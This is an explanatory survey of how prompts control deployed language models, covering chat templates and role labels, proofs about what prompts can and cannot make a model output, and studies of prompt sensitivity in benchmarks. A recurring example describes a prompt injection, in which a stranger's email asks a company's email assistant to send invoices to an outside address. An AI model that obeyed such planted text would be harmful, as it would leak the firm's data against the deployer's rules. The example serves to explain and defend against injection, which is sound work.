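# Prompts as a means of controlling deployed language models: reliability, injection and limits

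## What a prompt is and who can write to it

A large language model is a program that continues text. The company that trains it, called the provider, uses a very large body of writing to set billions of internal numbers called weights. The provider then offers the finished model to the public, or to other companies, called deployers, that build products on it. After that, the easiest way to change what the model does is to change its prompt. In everyday speech, a prompt is the question a person types into a chat window. For controlling a model, it is more useful to define the prompt as all the text the model receives, whoever wrote it. That includes standing instructions, earlier messages, and any emails, files or web pages the surrounding software has fetched.

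Kim, Choi and colleagues observe in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) that in many settings users change only the instructions and leave a model's weights, training data and decoding procedure alone. They varied the prompts given to three small open models, the largest with about 7 billion weights, and held everything else constant. Both the models' judgments and the evidence they selected changed measurably. Prompts therefore give some control over a model's behavior, but how much, and to whom, depends partly on how the text gets into the model.

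Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant built on a model rented from a provider. The company's standing instructions include a rule against forwarding mail outside the firm. When an employee asks which new messages are urgent, the assistant fetches the inbox. One message, from a stranger, contains a sentence asking the assistant to send copies of recent invoices to an outside address. That sentence is now part of the prompt, although nobody at the company wrote it or has read it yet.

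### From text to tokens

Before the model can process any of this, software cuts the text into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, drawn from a fixed vocabulary, and the model handles each one as a number. Images and sound can become tokens too. From a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each entry in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one entry, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Repeating this loop a few hundred or a few thousand times produces a reply.

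In symbols, let x be the prompt, y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on the tokens of the reply, and θ the weights. The probability of a whole reply is then

P(y | x) = p_θ(y₁ | x) × p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × p_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Writing to the prompt changes only x in this expression. The model keeps only θ from one reply to the next, and θ stays the same. If the email assistant seems to remember what the employee wrote ten minutes ago, that is because the software has put those words into x again.

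The sequence has to fit within the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. The sequence includes the firm's instructions, the conversation so far, the fetched emails and the reply in progress.

### The chat template

A sequence of tokens does not itself separate the participants in a conversation, so software called a chat template adds markers that do. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used library for running open models, describes the procedure. An application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with content and a role, which is a label for where the text came from. The template joins the messages into one sequence and inserts control tokens, special markers that show where a message begins or ends and which role it has.

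The markers work only because the model saw them in training. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, an older guide, explains that all language models, including those tuned for chat, operate on linear sequences of tokens and have no built-in handling of roles. They learn to handle roles from many training conversations in the same format. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were tuned from the same base model but use different markers, and according to Hugging Face, such models perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

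A template normally ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. If a developer leaves the marker out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A developer can also write the first few words of the answer after the marker, such as the opening of a structured data record, so that the model completes the record instead of starting with a pleasantry. Engineers call this prefilling, and it means that someone other than the model can write part of the assistant's turn.

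How many roles there are varies. Hugging Face lists user, assistant and system as the common ones. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, has five:

- system, for messages that OpenAI adds
- developer, for messages from the company that builds the application
- user, for input from the person using it
- assistant, for the model's own output
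- tool, for the output of a program such as a web search or a mail client

(That is the October 2025 version. OpenAI announced a new one on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganised the guidance around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in both philosophy and practice.) Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell note in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models that reason at length before they answer have a further label for the reasoning. On their account, each label encodes who is speaking, how to interpret the content and what to generate next.

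For the email assistant, the assembled sequence looks roughly like this at the moment when the model starts on its answer:

| Position | Role label | Who wrote the text | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | system | the provider | general rules of conduct |
| 2 | developer | the firm | the assistant's job, the mail tools it can use, the ban on forwarding mail outside the firm |
| 3 | user | the employee | the question about urgent messages |
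| 4 | assistant | the model | a request to the mail tool for new messages |
| 5 | tool | everybody who sent mail that morning | the text of the messages, including the stranger's sentence |
| 6 | assistant | nobody yet | a marker that opens the answer |

The model produced this in two runs. In the first, it received the two sets of instructions and the question, and generated a request to the mail tool. The firm's software carried out the request, added the result to the end of the sequence under the tool label, and ran the model again on the whole sequence. OpenAI describes the same loop, which repeats until the model generates a signal that it has finished. A long task may take many rounds, and each can add more text that neither the firm nor the employee chose.

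The application, not the model, sets the role labels, and the stranger cannot choose one. A label identifies the channel through which text arrived, not its author. A colleague's email and the stranger's both arrive under the tool label. In OpenAI's definitions, the user label is also a "catch-all" for data that an application supplies to the model. If the employee had pasted the stranger's email into the chat window, the same sentence would have arrived under the employee's label. OpenAI's format lets an application mark a span inside a message as untrusted text, which helps if the application knows which spans to mark.

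### What stays writable after release

Talking to a model does not change its weights. They stay fixed until the provider replaces them, while the prompt can be changed at any time with almost no effort. Providers sometimes replace weights quickly too. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in June 2025 the company rolled back a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. The notes also list a system prompt update on 22 January 2026 that gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality. In *Prompt Governance?*, a review of research and policy on system prompts, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) find that providers often use such quick edits as reactive fixes.

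Other methods of controlling a model act at different points in the process. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, which changes θ. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal numerical state while it computes, without changing the weights or the prompt. Constrained decoding uses software to exclude, at every step, any next token that would break a required format. Ordinary code around the model controls which tools it can call and can inspect a call before carrying it out. The firm with the email assistant could write a few lines of such code to compare every recipient's address with the firm's domain.

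Providers can also adjust settings. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasons at some levels. It also lowered another level by accident, and restored that one on 4 February.

Not everyone can use all of these methods. A deployer that rents a model always controls the prompt and its own code. It can fine-tune the model or constrain its output only if the provider offers those options. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a closed model seldom gets. An ordinary user can write prompts and change whatever settings the product exposes. An outsider can influence the model only through the prompt, and only if some of the outsider's text is included in it.

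### Who writes, and what each writer can see

"System prompt" is the usual name for instructions that apply to a whole conversation, whether the provider or the deployer wrote them. Neumann and colleagues call the combined provider, deployer and user instructions a "prompt stack", and they point out that its writers cannot fully see one another's constraints.

The provider writes first, with the least knowledge of the particular case. OpenAI can insert system messages into any request that reaches its models, but it writes them for a huge range of products rather than for a specific one such as an email assistant. Most providers keep these messages confidential, according to Neumann and colleagues, and many models have instructions to refuse users' requests to see them. Some companies publish theirs voluntarily.

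A deployer has wide control over the prompt. A developer who uses OpenAI's models can send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that no model generated. The deployer also controls what the tools return and can log everything its own software sends. However, OpenAI acknowledges that developers may not know about the system messages it places above theirs, or what those messages contain, and that they may not receive the model's hidden reasoning either.

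Users typically see their own messages, the replies, and sometimes the traffic to and from tools. The employee in the example probably doesn't know that the firm has banned outside forwarding, and would find out only by asking for something to be forwarded outside. Many products also let users save lasting preferences, such as a tone of voice, which the software adds to later prompts, so a sentence the user wrote months ago can still affect the replies.

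Third parties write to the prompt without an account or a contract, and usually without intending to. Nearly everyone who emails the firm is one of them. They can't see the rest of the prompt. Their text, which may come from web pages, emails, files or tools, is untrusted content that the model should use as information but not obey. Providers train their models to give priority to instructions from more trusted roles. When a model follows an instruction planted in untrusted content anyway, security researchers call it prompt injection.

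Usually, nobody reads the whole prompt from all four writers before the model acts on it. The provider wrote its rules months earlier. The firm has not seen the morning's mail, and the employee has not seen the rules or, yet, the stranger's message. The model's information is also incomplete. OpenAI explains that when a developer connects to the model directly, it cannot tell whether a separate person is at the other end or how its output relates to what that person sees.

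### Why the interface is a narrow one

The firm wants to stop any mail from leaving the company, but a prompt can only state that rule in words, which need interpreting. If the prompt forbids sending mail "outside the firm", it is unclear whether that covers mail to the firm's external accountants, mail to an employee's private address, or a calendar invitation that quotes an email. A programmer who wrote the rule as code would have to settle these points before the program ran, whereas the author of a prompt can leave them open without noticing.

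A prompt's length is also limited. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds what the model can process, OpenAI truncates it, favouring the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know which parts the model still receives. In November 2025 the company introduced a model for long programming jobs that works across several context windows by compaction, which replaces earlier text with a shorter version. With either method, an instruction written at the start may later be shortened or missing.

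A language model receives instructions, questions, retrieved pages and its own earlier output as what Ye and colleagues call "a single continuous stream of tokens". The role markers that divide the stream are also tokens in it. An ordinary mail program keeps its own instructions separate from the messages it handles, so it displays the sentences in a message without running them.

A trained model processes the stream, and its only response to any of the text is the distribution p_θ over continuations. Writing a ban into x makes some continuations less probable. Constrained decoding would remove them entirely, and a check on the recipient's address would stop the mail program from sending, but a ban in the prompt does neither. How much less probable the forbidden continuation becomes depends on how θ was trained, how the ban is worded, and what other text is in the window, including, in this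 case, text written by a stranger.

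## What a prompt can and cannot make a model do

Since the weights stay fixed, a writer can control the model only through the choice of prompt. The first question is whether any prompt makes the model produce a given reply. Finding that prompt is a further problem, and finding one that works for every email that might arrive is harder still. Theorists have worked on these problems since about 2023. Some have proved that prompts can make a model compute anything a computer can. Others have proved that for some long lists of yes/no questions, no prompt of a given length produces the right answers. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the model and about the length and kind of prompt.

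In this literature, "prompt" usually means only the text that a controller chooses to put in front of a query that the controller does not choose.

### Control of a single token

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) apply control theory, which studies the states a machine can reach under a given control signal, to language models. For a language model, the state is the text so far. The controller cannot alter the starting text x₀ but can place a prompt u in front of it. An output y is reachable from x₀ if some u makes the model itself generate y immediately after x₀. The reachable output set R(x₀) contains all such outputs. Bhargava and colleagues assume greedy decoding, in which software always picks the most probable token, so each prompt leads to exactly one output.

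A model would be fully controllable if every sequence of tokens were reachable from every starting text. Nobody can check that many sequences, so they also define a version that experiments can estimate. Given a collection of pairs, each with a starting text and a wanted output, a model is k-ε controllable on the collection if

P(y ∉ R_k(x₀)) ≤ ε

where R_k(x₀) is the set of outputs that prompts of at most k tokens can reach. In words, short prompts fail for at most a fraction ε of the pairs.

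The tests used three open models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which are small and old by 2026 standards. Each test started with text from Wikipedia and used search algorithms to look for a prompt of up to 10 tokens that would make the model output a single target token.

| Wanted token | How often the search reached it |
|---|---|
| the token that really came next in the article | at least 97% of the time, in all three models |
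| one of the 75 tokens the model rated most probable | at least 85% of the time, in all three models |
| a token drawn evenly from the whole ranking, likeliest to least likely | 46% of the time, in Falcon-7b |

The search failed for more than half of the targets in the bottom row. Surprisingly, where it succeeded, the length of prompt required hardly depended on how improbable the token had been. Some of the least probable tokens in the vocabulary became the most likely next token after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. A continuation's low probability after ordinary text is therefore poor evidence that no text can produce it. The percentages are lower bounds, since a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists.

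Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a prompt can control a single attention layer, the component through which tokens influence one another. The layer's output at each position is a weighted average of vectors, some from the fixed text x₀ and some from the prompt u. Suppose the contribution of x₀ points away from the wanted output by some distance. If that distance exceeds k × γ, no prompt of k tokens can cancel it. The value of γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum size of the token vectors. The prompt's influence on the layer therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of tokens in it. The theorem does not cover real models, which stack dozens of such layers with other operations in between.

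The 97% applies to a single token, but a reply has hundreds, and the share of outputs that prompts can reach must fall quickly as outputs get longer. Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens. Under greedy decoding each prompt yields one output, so 10-token prompts can reach at most about one in 65,000 of the possible 11-token outputs, and a far smaller share of longer ones. Most of those outputs are gibberish, so a more important limit in practice is that the search found a separate prompt for each starting text, after seeing that text. The firm with the email assistant needs one set of instructions that works for all the mail it has not yet received. Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs and longer interactions to future work.

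### Limits on prompts made of ordinary tokens

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, take up the problem of one prompt for many queries. A hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens, the kind anybody can type. (A soft prompt consists of numerical vectors found by training, which go into the model where the tokens' own vectors would go.) In their setting a task is a finite list of N queries xᵢ with correct answers yᵢ. The same prompt P goes in front of every query, and its score is the average loss

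−(1/N) × Σ log p(yᵢ | P, xᵢ)

which is low when the model gives the correct answers high probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A prompt "solves" the task at level α if the loss is at most α. Yu and colleagues also cap the prompt's length at c × Lᵈ tokens, where L is the length of the longest answer and c and d are constants. An exponent d below 1 means prompts much shorter than long answers, and one above 1 allows prompts much longer than the answers.

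Deciding whether a suitable prompt exists for a given transformer and task is NP-complete. Checking a proposed prompt is easy, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can settle every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof uses 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle in which the goal is to determine whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions. For each such puzzle, it constructs a transformer and a task for which a suitable prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The result holds even for a single query with a single answer, and also under greedy decoding.

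This is a worst-case result in which the transformer itself is part of the problem's input. The search can still succeed for the models people use, and Bhargava and colleagues' algorithms usually did. But the firm's main worry is that some text from a stranger could make the assistant write a forwarding command. That is also a question of whether a prompt exists, and no efficient general procedure can be counted on to show that none does.

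Yu and colleagues then prove that no fixed model has a prompt for every task. More exactly, for some sets of queries and some loss level, every transformer fails on some set of answers, whatever the choice of c and d. The proof uses two queries whose outputs grow more alike as the prompt in front of them gets longer. Long answers need long prompts, so the model cannot give each query its own long answer. The theorem depends on answers having no maximum length. They show that if there is a maximum, and no query is the beginning of another, someone who knows the queries in advance can design a transformer that has a prompt for every set of answers.

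When d is below 1 and the answers are long enough, a short prompt barely changes the average loss per token. A model that does badly on the task without a prompt does almost as badly with one. This happens because, as the answer grows, the prompt becomes a smaller part of the text that the model averages over.

This is compatible with the everyday experience that four words asking for replies in French will turn a very long reply into French. The loss scores each token of the correct answer given all the correct tokens before it, and after a page of French, any decent model will continue in French without instructions. Suppose the four words make the opening of the French answer 500 million times more probable. That is an improvement of about 20 nats, or 0.002 nats per token over an answer of 10,000 tokens. The average hardly moves, as the theorem states, but the instruction has still decided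 which answer the user gets. The dilution is more worrying for an instruction that the earlier text of the reply does not reinforce, such as a ban on mentioning a client's name that first becomes relevant on page thirty. How long "long enough" is depends on the model, and the theorem does not specify a length.

No short prompt can produce some long answers, because there are fewer short prompts than long answers. This limit does not depend on attention. For example, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100 ≈ 2^1,661 prompts of 100 tokens, but 2,000 unrelated yes/no questions have 2^2,000 possible patterns of answers. Each prompt fixes at most one pattern, so fewer than one pattern in 10^102 has a prompt of this length. Random sampling does not help, because a prompt can make at most one pattern more likely than not.

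The counting argument applies only when the answers are unrelated. "Answer yes if the message mentions an invoice" determines 2,000 answers in a dozen tokens because the answers follow a rule that the model can already apply. A deployer who wants a long list of exceptions with no common pattern has to spell them out, which makes the prompt longer.

When d is above 1, long prompts cause the opposite problem. Yu and colleagues consider two queries of the same length that end in the same token, and an answer longer than either. They prove that if a sufficiently long prompt gets the model to give this answer to one query, it also gets the model to give it to the other, with almost the same loss. They call this the "Prompt Dominating Answer Phenomenon". For N queries of equal length with different answers, the loss cannot fall much below ln N, which is what a model would score by guessing evenly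 among the N answers. They conclude that prompting has no scaling law like that of training, where more data keeps improving results.

The theorem establishes what must happen eventually, but "sufficiently long" again depends on the model, through constants that the theorem leaves open. A deployer therefore cannot use it to determine whether trouble starts at ten thousand tokens or ten billion. The theorem also requires inputs of equal length with an identical last token, which is a real restriction.

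Neither proof applies between these extremes, where the prompt's length is proportional to the answer's. Yu and colleagues show that such prompts avoid both problems for certain transformers and tasks, and they advise keeping the prompt in proportion to the answer. This advice goes somewhat further than their theorem, which proves only that suitable transformers exist.

### How many examples a prompt needs

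A prompt that works on the examples somebody tried may still fail on new ones. Yu and colleagues bound the difference. Draw N examples independently from the same source as future cases, and let T be the size of the vocabulary. Then with probability 1 − δ, for every prompt of at most L tokens at once, the success rate on the examples differs from the true success rate by at most

(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N

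Keeping the difference under ten percentage points takes about 945,000 examples with 100-token prompts, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 95% confidence. The constants behind that figure are loose. Counting the possible prompts and applying Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook bound on sampling error, lowers it to about 58,000, which is still far more examples than most developers will ever collect.

The number is so large because the bound has to hold for every prompt, including one chosen because it happened to fit the examples. If the developer writes the prompt before looking at the examples and uses them only as a test, about 185 examples are enough by Hoeffding's inequality.

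Yu and colleagues also prove that the dependence on prompt length is real. With the same vocabulary, there is a transformer and a source of examples for which there is very probably a 100-token prompt that fits 267 examples but fails on nearly everything else. They constructed that transformer for the proof, and ordinary models may behave much better, but a long prompt tuned on a few dozen cases has no general guarantee of working on others.

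### What the writer leaves out

Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, study the limit set by how much a prompt conveys about what its writer wants. In their model, a user with a task in mind writes a prompt. The system interprets the prompt, possibly rewriting or filtering it, and solves the task it infers. They measure the loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra log loss, in nats, from predicting with the system's distribution instead of the ideal one. They prove that this loss can have a positive floor that no amount of data or training can lower.

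Their illustration is a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale.

1. The true severity θ lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The ideal prediction of the treatment needed is a bell curve centred on θ, with standard deviation σ.
2. If the model centres its bell curve on μ instead, the loss is (θ − μ)² / 2σ².
3. Each of the ten numbers covers an interval of width 0.1. The model cannot tell where in the interval the patient is, so its best choice of μ is the midpoint.
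4. The average squared distance from the midpoint of an interval of width Δ is Δ²/12, here 1/1,200.
5. Dividing by 2σ² gives a floor of 1/(2400σ²).

At σ = 0.1 the floor is about 0.042 nats, which is small because the typical error in locating θ, about 0.03, is well below the biological spread of 0.1. At σ = 0.01 the floor would be a hundred times larger.

But a patient may instead write "7.4", which cuts the intervals to 0.01 and the floor to about 0.0004 nats, and each further digit divides the floor by another hundred. So the floor in the example comes from the ten-point form, which ordinary language doesn't have to follow. Mguni and colleagues could better object that patients cannot tell 7.4 from 7.3. That is probably true, but then the patients themselves lack the information, and a blood test would help more than a better interface.

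The general theorem makes the same issue visible. Suppose there are K equally likely tasks, with total probability α among everything the user might want. Suppose also that no single way of responding does well on any two of them, so that the average loss over the pair is always at least δ. Let B be an upper limit on the information about the task that survives writing and interpretation. Then the user's average loss is at least

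α × δ × [1 − (B + log 2) / log K]

whenever the bracket is positive. The proof rests on Fano's inequality, which limits how often anyone can guess one of K possibilities from B worth of information.

The argument depends on B. A hundred tokens can carry up to 1,661 bits, so the raw capacity of text becomes an obstacle only when there are more than 2^1,662 tasks to tell apart. Mguni and colleagues recognize that raw length is not the relevant quantity. They note that a longer context does not automatically remove the floor, and that interaction, images or more structured input might lower it. But their broader claim, that language itself is too narrow an interface for a general problem solver, requires B to be small, and the theorem takes B as given rather than showing that it is small.

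It is often small because people leave things out. The email firm's ban on sending mail "outside the firm" left three points open, including whether the external accountants count as outside. Those points allow eight possible rules, so identifying the intended one takes three bits, and the prompt supplies none. With B = 0 and K = 8, the bracket is 2/3. δ depends on how often the rules disagree. That may be rare, so the average loss could look negligible even if the accountants' mail goes wrong every time. Three more sentences in the prompt would remove this floor.

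Mguni and colleagues' other lower bound on loss comes from a provider's safety rules rather than from missing information. If the rules restrict what the model may output and the ideal answer lies outside the permitted range, even a solver that understands the task perfectly must lose at least the distance from the ideal to the nearest permitted answer. Their example is a triage system that may not put the probability of an emergency above some cap. If the true probability is 0.9 and the cap is 0.5, the unavoidable loss is about 0.37 nats. If this happens in a tenth of cases, the average loss is at least 0.037 nats.

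In their definitions, however, the permitted range depends on the prompt as well as the case. They mention a cautious mode that applies when structured evidence is missing, and if a doctor supplies that evidence, the mode and its cap may no longer apply. For prompts to be unable to change the floor, the restriction would have to apply whatever anyone writes, and trained habits are seldom that absolute.

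### Proofs that prompting is universal

Despite these limits, several proofs show that prompts can make some transformers perform any computation. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that prompting is Turing complete, meaning that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any function a computer can, for inputs of any length, when given a prompt for that function. The prompt is a program of simple instructions for a machine with two tapes, such as "move left", "write 1" or "jump to another instruction if the current cell is 0". The transformer executes them one at a time and writes out a record of its steps so that it can reconstruct the state of the machine. It needs this record because transformers that answer immediately cannot even compute whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

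Qiu and colleagues chose the weights by hand so that the transformer would run such programs. They assume exact arithmetic and as many written steps as the program needs. They also replace ordinary attention with "hardmax" attention, which gives all the weight to the best match, so a token can keep its full influence however much text surrounds it. Yu and colleagues assume softmax attention, which gives every earlier token some weight, so each token's share shrinks as the text grows.

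Yu and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with their theorem to the special construction of Qiu's transformer. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because the theorem covers every transformer of the type they define, including specially constructed ones. The difference in attention also matters, as does the difference in what counts as an answer in each paper. Yu and colleagues score the model's entire output, while Qiu and colleagues extract the result from a long record of intermediate steps. A universal machine can answer the 2,000 unrelated questions if the prompt contains the answers. This does not conflict with the counting argument, because universality sets no limit on the prompt's length.

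Other proofs concern soft prompts, which are vectors placed in front of the input. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) showed that a single attention head with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function if given the right soft prompt. Petrov had set out to prove the opposite, as he explains in his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025). He had already shown that a prefix cannot change how a layer divides its attention among the parts of the user's text, and can only add a bias to the layer's output. This seemed to point towards an impossibility proof, but he could not complete one. The construction that worked uses the attention from the user's text to the prefix. The prefix serves as a table of stored cases, and the output comes from the entries that best match the input.

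Petrov acknowledges that the proofs are far from practice, since they ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic, let inputs grow without bound, and construct the models instead of training them. He considers it an open question whether models trained on internet text have the property. The earlier *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that some sufficiently strong transformer is universal under soft prompts, but also that for a given single layer there are datasets that no soft prompt of any length can make it memorise.

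More recent work removes the need for hand-picked weights. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove that, given a suitable soft prompt, even one attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a broad class of reasonably smooth functions. The prompt contains one vector for each known value of the function, and the layer averages the values nearest to the query. Nearly all the knowledge is therefore in the prompt, so greater accuracy requires a larger prompt. For a function that varies in ten dimensions, halving the error bound can take 64 times as many vectors, and the vectors themselves have to grow. These results don't help a company that rents a closed model and can send it only text.

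In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) found a single system prompt, made of ordinary tokens, under which a trained model correctly applied all 1,857 rules of a Lag system that can simulate any computer. A Lag system is an old and very simple model of computation that repeatedly reads the first symbols of a string, looks up a rule, and appends the result at the end. The trained model was Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, which is publicly available. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, had earlier done the same with Gemini 1.5 Pro and a system of 2,027 rules.

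So universality does not always need specially constructed weights, but it does need greedy decoding and software that moves the model's window along the string and feeds it two symbols at a time. At each step the model only has to look up one rule correctly. The system prompt is the same for every computation, and the program to run is in the string. Lewandowski and colleagues infer that when language models fail reasoning tests, the cause is a failure to find the right prompt rather than a limit on what the models can compute. That follows if the model can work through billions of tiny steps, but the result does not show that some paragraph of English would make the same model reason well in a reply of ordinary length.

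Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give a reason to expect that ordinary prompts cannot produce some target behaviours. They treat a trained model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with a range of hypotheses from its training and reweights them using the prompt as evidence. Suppose a predictor has learned from coins of every possible bias. A long enough run of tosses in the prompt will make it predict heads with a probability of 80%. But no run of tosses will make it treat the coin's chance of heads as either 20% or 80% and nothing in between, because evidence that favours both of those values favours the values between them more. On their analysis, only a change in the weights overcomes limits of this kind, although soft prompts can get around some of them by putting the model into internal states that no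 sequence of tokens produces.

Lewandowski and colleagues found their system prompt through an automated search, which proposed wordings, tested them on the rules and used the failures to propose better ones, until none of the 1,857 rules failed. This method requires a complete list of cases with known correct results, and the firm with the email assistant has no such list.

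## How much results depend on wording, format and model version

Without a list of test cases, the firm with the email assistant will probably write its instructions by hand, try a few versions and keep one that seems to work. Another employee would have worded the same instructions differently. Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's results when a prompt's wording or format changes but its meaning does not. Researchers disagree about how large it is, partly because they measure different things.

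### How researchers measure it

The simplest measure is the spread, which is the accuracy under the best prompt minus the accuracy under the worst. The standard deviation describes how far the scores typically lie from their average. Anyone comparing models also needs to know whether a change of prompt reorders them. For that, researchers rank K models under two prompts and compute Spearman's rank correlation,

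ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. With four models, swapping two neighbours already lowers ρ to 0.8.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, reviews the early findings. Sclar and colleagues (2024) varied only separators, capitalization and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats. The largest gap occurred with LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million test items. The paraphrases changed the models' ranking as well as their scores.

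The spread between the best and worst scores depends only on the two most extreme prompts, so it can only grow as researchers try more of them. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, trying 30 different characters to separate the worked examples in the prompt. The model scored 78.6% with an at sign and 33.0% with a question mark, a spread of about 46 points. But the average was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounted for more than half of the variance. Someone who picked a separator at random would usually have lost far less than 46 points. Three smaller open models had spreads of 18 to 29 points on the same exam. Larger models were not reliably steadier, since Llama-3.1-70B had a wider spread than Llama-3.1-8B on a test of common sense. Telling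 Qwen2.5-7B which separator the prompt used raised its MMLU score by 14 points.

### Unstable models or rigid scoring

Some of this variation comes from the software that marks the answers. In multiple-choice tests, the software often compares the probabilities the model assigns to the option labels, such as A, B, C and D, without using the model's written reply. If the model would have begun its reply with a sentence, all four probabilities may be tiny, and comparing them is a poor guide to the answer it would have reached. Other software searches the reply for an exact pattern and marks a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it differently.

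Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much results depend on the prompt template. They ran four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, along with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks, three multiple-choice and three with free answers. They used 12 templates that GPT-4o had produced by paraphrasing, which differed in the wording of the instructions, the option labels and the way they asked for an answer. They used greedy decoding to avoid random sampling. They scored the answers with conventional software where it existed, and also used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge all of them. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

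On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, conventional scoring put Gemma-2's accuracy anywhere from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The ranking of the four open models became steadier on all three multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Average rank correlation, conventional scoring | Average rank correlation, model as judge |
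|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, the conventional scoring software recognises equivalent formulas, and the rank correlation was already 0.96, the same as with the judge. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of scoring. Their evidence is strong for average accuracy but weaker for rankings on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, where the correlation reaches 0.90 only when they add the three proprietary models. Those models are probably so far ahead that changing the template would not move an open model above them.

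The remedy also relies on a second model with its own prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording a judge's instructions made its verdicts less consistent on every task tested, including rating a text's coherence. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the easier task of comparing a reply with a known answer. On ARC-Challenge, the results were nearly the same with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and the human raters' majority verdicts closely matched the judge's.

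A reply that scores badly only because of its format can still cause a real failure in a product. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, put the same questions into five formats and collected 140,000 replies from four open models. The average spread between the best and worst format was 2 percentage points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76 for Phi-4. When the prompt demanded a bare JSON record, a standard format for structured data, Phi-4 began 85% of its replies with code-block markers. The software could extract an answer from only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. Mehta cut replies off after 24 tokens, which severely lowers the scores of replies with any preamble, and the models are old. Still, a correct date is useless if the email assistant passes it to the firm's calendar program in a record the program cannot read. Constrained decoding would solve that problem without changing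 the prompt's wording.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Hua and colleagues also had people mark one model's answers to 300 questions, 50 from each benchmark, each asked under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, changing the template never changed whether the answer was right. This share ranged from 52% on GPQA to 88% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts.

Hua and colleagues take these figures as further evidence that templates matter little. That may be right for average accuracy, but many individual answers can change without moving the average much, because gains and losses offset each other. If a new wording turns 100 out of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 90 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by one percentage point although 190 answers have changed.

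Their ARC-Challenge results illustrate how well the two findings fit together. Raters found that 14% of Gemma-2's answers changed correctness under some template. Suppose those answers were pure coin tosses, decided afresh for every template. On a test of 1,172 questions, the size of the standard ARC-Challenge test set, the accuracy would then have a standard deviation of

√(0.14 × 0.25 / 1,172) ≈ 0.005

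which is the figure Hua and colleagues report for that model. The steady average is therefore no evidence that the individual answers are steady.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions about facts and mathematics and tested 13 models, up to GPT-4.1, without random sampling. Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points, but for up to 23% of questions, the result under the original wording differed from the most common result across the rewordings. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 of the rewordings and judged that 92–98% asked exactly the same thing as the original, so changes in meaning explain only a little of these differences.

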